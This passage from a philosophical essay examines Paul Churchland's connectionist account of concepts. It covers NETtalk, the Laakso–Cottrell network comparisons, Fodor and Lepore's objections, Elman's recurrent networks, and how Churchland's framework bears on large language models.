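The family would have to be larger still to fit the damage experiment, in which Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg added a random amount between -0.5 and 0.5 to every weight in a trained network. The average change was 0.25, compared with an average weight size of 0.8, and it had little effect on performance. Taken literally, Churchland's definition means that these changes replaced the network's whole theory of English pronunciation with another, even though it still pronounced English much as before.

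Churchland did not claim that NETtalk had concepts like a person's. Its makers also called it too simple to be a good model of how children learn to read. Children can talk and know what many words mean before they start learning to spell, whereas NETtalk had no representation of whole words or their meanings.

### Could two networks share a concept?

Churchland thought that human concepts work on the same principle in much larger spaces, so two thoughts are similar in meaning if their activation vectors are close together. Fodor and the philosopher of language Ernest Lepore attacked this idea in their book *Holism* (1992). They pointed out that distance can only be measured between points in the same space. To compare one person's concept of a dog with another's, Churchland would first have to say when two people have the same space. That seems to require the axes of both spaces to have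 the same meanings, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

With networks the difficulty is plain. If one has three hidden units and another has ten, they have no axes in common, and there is no such thing as the distance from a point in one to a point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing distances within each network instead. Suppose that in the first network a red sample is .3 from a purple one and .9 from a green one, and that purple and green are .8 apart. In the second network the same three distances are .5, 1.6 and 1.4. The spaces have different axes and different scales, but the pattern of distances is almost identical, and the correlation between the two lists is very nearly 1. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the lists had no linear relationship.)

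Laakso and Cottrell applied this method to 627 color samples, which give 196,251 pairwise distances for each network. They trained networks with three hidden units to label each sample red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The first encoding used 12 light readings, each scaled between 0 and 1. The second used the readings in binary, the third represented each reading as a bump of activity spread over five units, and the fourth used only the sample's serial number in a list sorted by color. For each encoding, they trained five networks from different random weights.

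After training, correlations were above .87 between networks with the same encoding and above .8 across the three encodings based on light readings. Some of this agreement existed before training, since the first and third encodings already had a correlation of nearly 1. The binary encoding is better evidence, because its correlation with the other two was only about .6 at the input.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn. Among those with three to ten, the number evidently made little difference: the networks had an average correlation of .934 with one another, while their correlation with the input patterns averaged only .232 for light readings and .333 for serial numbers. But networks trained on light readings had a correlation of only about .3 with networks trained on serial numbers. Laakso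 and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely cause. Still, the networks with the most different "senses" correlated least, and they bear most directly on Fodor and Lepore's question.

Some of the correlation reflects what the experimenters taught, because all the networks learned the same five color labels. A network that must turn on one of five outputs will tend to group its samples into five clusters, so any two such networks will have short distances within colors and longer ones between them. The result still shows that networks with different numbers of units can have comparable representations, which Fodor and Lepore had doubted anyone could establish. It does not show that networks would arrive at the same concepts without being given the same categories.

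### Similar brain states and similar meanings

Churchland called the experiment a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answered a different question. They argued that the axes of a hidden layer's space are units and its points are states of the network, whereas the axes of a space of meanings would have to be properties that things can have, such as hardness or weight. Finding similar states in networks of different sizes therefore shows nothing about meaning unless similar states are also shown to have similar meanings.

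Fodor and Lepore gave the example of two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also thinks that rocks are fairly animate, while the other has no notion of animacy at all. Their concepts match on every axis they share, but it is doubtful that the two people have similar concepts of a rock. Fodor and Lepore added that similarity would be a poor substitute for sameness even if Churchland could measure it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that let "dead" apply to both would assign the wrong truth values to ordinary sentences.

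Churchland had by then changed his account in a way that partly answers this. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, quotes him as saying that a point gets its meaning from its position among other meaningful points together with its causal relations to features of the world. The causal relations are needed because distances alone cannot settle whether five clusters of points represent five colors or five vowels. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare only because they knew which sample had produced each one. Fodor and Lepore anticipated this reply and asked why, if causal relations fix some meanings, they should not fix all of them and make the distances unnecessary.

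Shea uses distances between activation vectors to identify the things that have meaning. He treats a cluster of nearby vectors as a single representation, much as the same word can be written in different handwriting, and holds that the cluster's relations to the world determine what it represents. Networks with different numbers of hidden units can then have clusters with the same meaning, so Fodor and Lepore's objection about mismatched axes fails. This seems the best way to rescue Churchland's idea, but it gives up much of it, because the arrangement of the clusters no longer contributes to what they mean. Two networks could also share meanings without a high correlation, since they could have the same clusters in different arrangements. Shea cites work by Dawson and colleagues (2000) in which networks trained on the same task developed different arrangements.

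Neuroscientists now use much the same procedure as Laakso and Cottrell, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how it can produce contradictory findings when researchers infer from similar distances that two systems work by similar mechanisms. Brown and Farivar's *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) argues that comparing distances pair by pair cannot capture the overall shape of a space. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature with many competing measures and no agreed account of what makes two neural systems alike. Whether separately trained models converge therefore depends partly on which measure a researcher picks, and a high score on one measure does not settle Churchland's dispute with Fodor and Lepore.

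A study of human color vision avoided one weakness of the 1998 experiment. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, the researchers matched activity across people's brains using responses to black-and-white images, and only then tested whether information about color carried over from one brain to another. It did, and because color played no part in the matching, the matching could not have produced the agreement about color. One of the researchers, Bannert, cautioned in Neuroscience News' *Your Red Is My Red* that this does not show that red looks the same to everyone. The same design would suit artificial networks. Researchers could match two networks on one task, then test whether they agree on another for which they had no labels in common.

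## Whether small networks can support conclusions about minds

The sonar network and NETtalk each did one narrow job, so Churchland needed an argument to get from them to people. The one in "On the Nature of Theories" runs roughly as follows:

1. Small artificial networks perform sophisticated cognitive tasks.
2. The hardware of the brain is not radically different from theirs.
3. So it is no mystery that brains can do the same things, or do them better.

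The conclusion is fairly safe as a claim about what is possible. NETtalk made errors, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that no system could pronounce English without stored pronunciation rules. Churchland also held that human concepts are partitions and prototypes, and that a person's theory of the world is a setting of weights. Those claims are true only if brains work as these networks do. A model's right answers cannot show this by themselves, because different processes can produce the same answer, as when a calculator and a schoolchild both get 56 for seven times eight.

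### Networks in "Could a Machine Think?"

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) used networks to argue that a machine might one day have a mind. They were answering the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but replies to Chinese messages by following a rulebook. He does this so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, so following a program cannot be enough for understanding.

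The Churchlands agreed that the Chinese room understands nothing but denied that this proves the general point. They imagined someone in the 1860s who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that James Clerk Maxwell is wrong to propose that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. The conclusion of a thought experiment may seem obvious only because we know so little about its subject.

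Churchland and Churchland's own doubts about rule-following programs came from engineering. A computer sends signals about a million times faster than a nerve, yet programs for recognizing objects took far longer than a real visual system. They concluded that the brain must have a better design for such jobs, and they used a three-layer network to illustrate it. The network is fast because all the units in a layer work at once. It stores information across all its weights, so it doesn't need a long search to find the relevant item. It also keeps working after losing some connections.

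The Churchlands' article doesn't mention NETtalk or the sonar network, and only its point about damage rests on the kind of measurement their makers took. The speed argument is about wiring, but researchers in the 1980s mostly simulated networks on ordinary computers, which worked through the connections in sequence and so had no speed advantage. The Churchlands also wrote that the computing time stays the same however complex the function is. That is true only if a network with the same number of layers can compute the function, and for some functions such a network would need an impractical number of units.

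The article is more cautious than "On the Nature of Theories". Churchland and Churchland admit that the model network "vastly oversimplifies" the brain and that their theory of how brains work may be wrong. Searle had also imagined a gymnasium full of people acting as the units of a network, with no understanding anywhere. Churchland and Churchland replied that a fair simulation of a brain would take at least 10^14 people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths, and that if every pathway followed the human pattern, the natural assumption would be that the system could think. That may be right, but the assumption is appealing because the simulation copies a brain faithfully, so it gives no reason to attribute thought to a network of a few hundred units that copies no part of a brain.

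### Jay F. Rosenberg's objections

In "Connectionism and Cognition" (1990), the philosopher Jay F. Rosenberg attacked the claim that small networks perform cognitive tasks. He pointed out that a laptop playing the board game Reversi also performs a cognitive task, in the sense that a person has to think to play. Few people would conclude that the laptop thinks, or that its program shows how people think.

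This works against the premise as Churchland stated it, because a Reversi program follows explicit rules. If good performance were enough, the program would support the sentential view just as well as NETtalk supports Churchland's. Churchland could naturally answer that how a system does the task matters, and that NETtalk learned from examples, stored no rules, and has parts somewhat like neurons. The Churchlands took this position in 1990, when they rejected Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation alone. But this answer makes the argument depend almost entirely on the likeness between networks and brains.

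Rosenberg also objected to Churchland's vocabulary. Churchland described networks as "theorizing", a word for something people do. A physicist who theorizes considers alternatives, gives reasons and can say what would count against the idea. The sonar network did none of these things. If Churchland calls what it did theorizing and then concludes that networks help us understand scientific theories, he has assumed part of his conclusion in his description.

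Churchland could reply that he meant the word seriously, as a proposal that human theorizing is this same process on a vast scale. Science does sometimes discover that two apparently different things are one. Physicists accepted Maxwell's identification of light with electromagnetic waves because the two matched in property after property. The sonar network and a theorizing physicist have much less in common. Both improve with experience and handle new cases, but beyond that the comparison soon becomes strained.

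Rosenberg's best objection is that telling things apart is not enough for cognition. A magnetized screwdriver distinguishes iron from brass by attracting only the iron, but nobody thinks it has a concept of iron. It even does better than the sonar network in one respect, because it works on pieces of iron it has never touched, while Gorman and Sejnowski tested their network on only one cylinder and one rock.

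Churchland could point out that the screwdriver, unlike the network, can't learn and has no internal states that place some cases closer together than others. Whether these differences give the network a concept of metal depends on what having a concept requires. Churchland and Rosenberg had both studied under the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that a response applies a concept only when the response has a place in reasoning. Someone with the concept of metal can infer that a spoon left in hot soup will burn the fingers. By that standard the sonar network has no concept of metal. But perhaps no animal has one either, and Churchland had always insisted that animals know things.

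One can side with Rosenberg about this network without requiring as much as Sellars did. Churchland and Churchland mention a bat for which an echo signifies a moth. The bat's response to the echo guides its flight and can lead it to a meal. They also describe an artificial retina, built by Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology, that responds to light much as a cat's retina does. They say that it cannot be said to see, because there is no further brain to receive its output. The sonar network's output did not feed into a larger system either. By the Churchlands' reasoning, the network should not count as recognizing metal, though it might model one part of a system that does.

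### How brainlike the networks were

*Connectionism Reconsidered* lists Churchland's 1989 book among several philosophical works that recommended connectionist models for being more like the brain than conventional programs. His most specific evidence was a network that Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski published in 1988. It received a small image of a smoothly curved surface, and its task was to compute the surface's curvature and orientation from the shading, whatever the direction of the light. It had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units.

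After training by back-propagation, many of the hidden units in Lehky and Sejnowski's network responded best to a bar or edge at a particular angle, as do many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Lehky and Sejnowski had not designed the units to do this, so the resemblance is more impressive than a similarity in wiring diagrams. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski used this network and NETtalk as the two main examples in their article on neural representation.

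The resemblance can't show how the cortex learned, however. In 1986 the physicist Ralph Linsker had used a quite different method to produce units that responded most strongly to edges at particular angles. His network received only random activity, with no task or right answers, and strengthened connections between units that were active together. If two such different procedures lead to similar units, finding those units in a brain is weak evidence for either procedure.

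The resemblance between network units and cortical cells also doesn't show what the cells are for. Biologists had usually described such cells as edge detectors, but the surfaces in Lehky and Sejnowski's images were smooth, and their network's edge-preferring units helped to report curvature. The researchers concluded that a unit's job depends on where it sends its signals as well as on what excites it. This was a valuable warning to neuroscientists, and it applies to Churchland too, because a unit in a network and a cell in the cortex can respond to the same patterns while doing different jobs.

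Churchland conceded that the brain probably does not learn by back-propagation. Part of his account can still hold, because a brain that arrives at useful weights by some other route can still represent things as activation vectors and divide its activation spaces into regions. But the sonar network and NETtalk show only that back-propagation can find good weights for certain tasks. They provide no evidence about whether the brain's own procedure can find such weights, or for which tasks.

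The networks also differed from brains in structure. Churchland and Churchland name three features that set the brain apart from a conventional computer: it processes signals in parallel, its basic units are simple and respond by degrees, and its connections often run in both directions. They thought the last feature especially important, because return connections make the brain's activity partly independent of the senses. NETtalk and the sonar network had the first two features, but activity in them ran only forward, from input to output. Each input was processed without affecting the next, so a brain built that way could react but could hardly plan, daydream or follow a sentence to its end.

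### Faces

In *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995), Churchland tried to bring these ideas to the general public. Yee (1996) describes the book as working up from simple vector coding to recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back into themselves. Its examples include recognizing faces, seeing depth and coordinating muscles.

The face network came from Cottrell's group. It took in a photograph as a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values and passed it through 80 hidden units. Its eight output units indicated whether the picture showed a face, whether the face was male or female, and whose it was. The training set had 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures without faces. According to Churchland, the network correctly identified 98 percent of new photographs of the same people. With people who were not in the training set, it always distinguished faces from other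 things but got their sex right only 81 percent of the time.

The 98 percent figure is for new pictures of familiar people, much like the sonar network's score on new echoes from familiar objects. The 81 percent figure is a better test of whether the network had learned something about male and female faces in general, and it shows that the network had, though imperfectly. Churchland could fairly claim more here than for the sonar network. Still, 11 people are very few to learn about human faces from, and the network had about 328,000 connections with which to learn those 11 people's faces.

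### Sentences

Language was the obvious challenge to Churchland, because the sentential view handles sentences best. He admitted in "On the Nature of Theories" that he had not yet dealt with language. The most promising work on it was by Elman, his colleague in San Diego.

Elman (1995), in *Language as a dynamical system*, describes two experiments with a simple recurrent network trained to predict the next word. After each word, the network copies the activity of its hidden units into context units. When the next word arrives, the hidden units receive both the word and that copy, so their response depends on what came before. Nobody has to prepare the right answers for training, because the right answer is always the next word in the text.

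In the first experiment, Elman used 29 nouns and verbs to make 10,000 short sentences. He gave each word its own input unit, so the code did not indicate that "dog" is more like "cat" than like "chase". No one can predict the next word exactly, so he compared the network's outputs with the actual probability of each word in that context. He measured the match by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they are in perfect proportion, and found an average of .916.

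Elman then examined his network's hidden units with the same kind of cluster analysis that Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had used on NETtalk's. The words separated into nouns and verbs. The verbs divided by whether they take an object, and the nouns divided into living and nonliving things, with further groups for people, large animals, small animals, food and breakable objects.

This is better evidence than NETtalk's split between vowels and consonants, because here the categories had to come from the order of the words, not the code. But Elman generated the sentences from templates that called for words of particular kinds, such as a human, then a verb of eating, then a food. The network recovered categories that he had used to write its training text, which was much tidier than real sentences.

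The second experiment used sentences with relative clauses. In "The boys who the dog chases run away", the verb "run" has to agree with "boys", although "dog" is nearer. The network, now with 70 hidden units, reached an average cosine of .852 and got the agreement right in sentences it had not been trained on. To find out how, Elman looked for the directions in activation space along which the hidden layer varied most. The position along one of them showed whether the subject was singular or plural. This difference lasted until the matching verb arrived, then disappeared when it was no longer needed.

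Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that distributed patterns like these cannot have parts in the way a sentence does, or that if they can, the network is just another way to build a conventional symbol system. Elman's results show that a network can track some grammatical structure without storing a diagram of the sentence, but not that it can do so for sentences of any length and with any vocabulary, which is the human ability that impresses linguists.

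Churchland used Elman's network in *The Engine of Reason* to argue that grammar does not require stored rules. Elman's own claim was narrower, since he did not deny that language follows rules and suggested that the weights could be thought of as implementing them. He also wrote that his first network "obviously knows nothing about the real semantic content" of its categories. The network was given only words, and it grouped "bread" with "cookies" and "sandwiches" because they appeared in similar places in sentences.

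### Would small networks grow into minds?

Fodor reviewed *The Engine of Reason* in the *Times Literary Supplement* under the title "West Coast fuzzy". McCarty (1995), in *two book reviews*, quotes him as calling the book a "hyperoptimistic account" of the field, far from the consensus of those working in it. Fodor's main complaint was that Churchland claimed we know many things about the mind that nobody yet knows. Given the evidence available in 1995, Fodor seems right, at least about memory, reasoning and language.

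In *Contrary Views*, a review of the Churchlands' 1998 collection *On the Contrary*, the psychologist Nick Chater (2000) accepted that networks could be good partial models of narrow skills, such as reading single words aloud, but thought those then in use were far too limited to model a whole mind. He said that researchers who tried to make networks reason with sentence-like structures had mostly found new ways to build those structures out of units. He added that there was "not even the ghost of a theory of meaning" for activation vectors, a criticism close to Fodor and Lepore's.

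The Churchlands answered the charge of limited power by citing a 1989 mathematical proof that a network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function as closely as one likes, given enough hidden units. They added that networks can learn such functions from examples. Chater objected that adding up enough simple waves can also approximate practically any curve, but this doesn't make it a good way to understand speech. The theorem does not establish how many units a task needs or guarantee that training will find the right weights. In the sonar experiment, a perfect setting existed for a network with only 60 weights and a threshold, but training failed to find it.

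Chater said that general-purpose networks could not, for example, get from the sound of speech to its meaning or from an image to a description of the scene. He thought such tasks would need complex structured representations of a kind that simple networks lack. He also thought that neither networks nor conventional programs could handle everyday knowledge, because each piece of it depends on so many others.

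The Churchlands' own history of artificial intelligence gives a further reason to be wary of small successes. Early rule-following programs played checkers, solved algebra problems and proved theorems, and for years they improved as computers did. Progress slowed in the late 1970s as researchers moved to realistic problems. The Churchlands use this history to explain why the older approach was failing. But networks in 1990 were in roughly the same position as those programs in the 1960s, with some striking results on small tasks and no record on large ones. The Churchlands thought networks would do better chiefly because of the speed of parallel processing and the way the brain itself is wired. Their argument depended on these reasons, and the small networks added little support.

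### Large language models

Networks have since gone well beyond NETtalk and done far more than Chater expected. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, which is essentially Elman's training task on a vastly larger scale. They can answer questions that require a great deal of everyday knowledge, and related systems transcribe speech and describe photographs.

The later success of networks on hard problems doesn't make NETtalk good evidence that they would succeed. Evidence supports a prediction to the extent that we would not expect to see it if the prediction were false. Chater thought networks would stall on hard problems, but he readily accepted that they could read single words aloud. Since both sides expected that success, it isn't evidence for either side. Chater also deserves some credit, because later networks needed new designs as well as more units.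 But researchers did not build sentence-like structures into the designs that succeeded, though critics had thought these would be necessary.

Matthew J. Brown argues in his 2026 Philosophy News essay that Churchland's framework applies to language models. They are still layers of units joined by weights, and he regards the technical changes since the 1980s as mostly insignificant for philosophy. If Churchland is right, he argues, then transforming vectors in a suitable activation space is reasoning, and the space itself is the model of the world. He is replying to people who deny that language models reason, who usually assume that reasoning is an orderly process in something like sentences, and to people who say these systems know nothing because they lack a model of the world.

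The argument depends on its "if", as Brown more or less acknowledges. It also covers one technical change only briefly. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in the text it is given, without any change in its weights. "On the Nature of Theories" describes learning as movement in weight space, so on that account this would not be learning. Churchland's later book *Plato's Camera* (2012) accommodates it better, because it describes a second kind of learning, in which a brain applies concepts it already has to a new domain while its synapses stay largely unchanged. That fits the case fairly well, but it means that Churchland's later framework is the one that carries over to language models.

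Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took the opposite view of language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because meaning connects words with something outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It might manage small talk, but it could not help an islander who is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Elman had similarly said of his own network that a full account of language would have to tie its categories to the body and the world.

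Brown answers that human writing contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a network that captures its structure should capture some of that knowledge secondhand. The practical claim in the octopus story has held up poorly, since language models now give sensible advice about situations they have never been in. It is harder to settle whether they understand the advice. Bender and Koller can say that good advice is only more performance, as Jay F. Rosenberg said about Reversi.

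The models are also less useful than one might expect for an argument about brains. Philosophy News grants that they are less biologically realistic than the recurrent networks Churchland favored, and they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their success is also awkward for one of his oldest claims, that sentences hold only a small and unusual part of what people know. The models learned most of what they store from sentences, even though they store it as weights, as he would have predicted.
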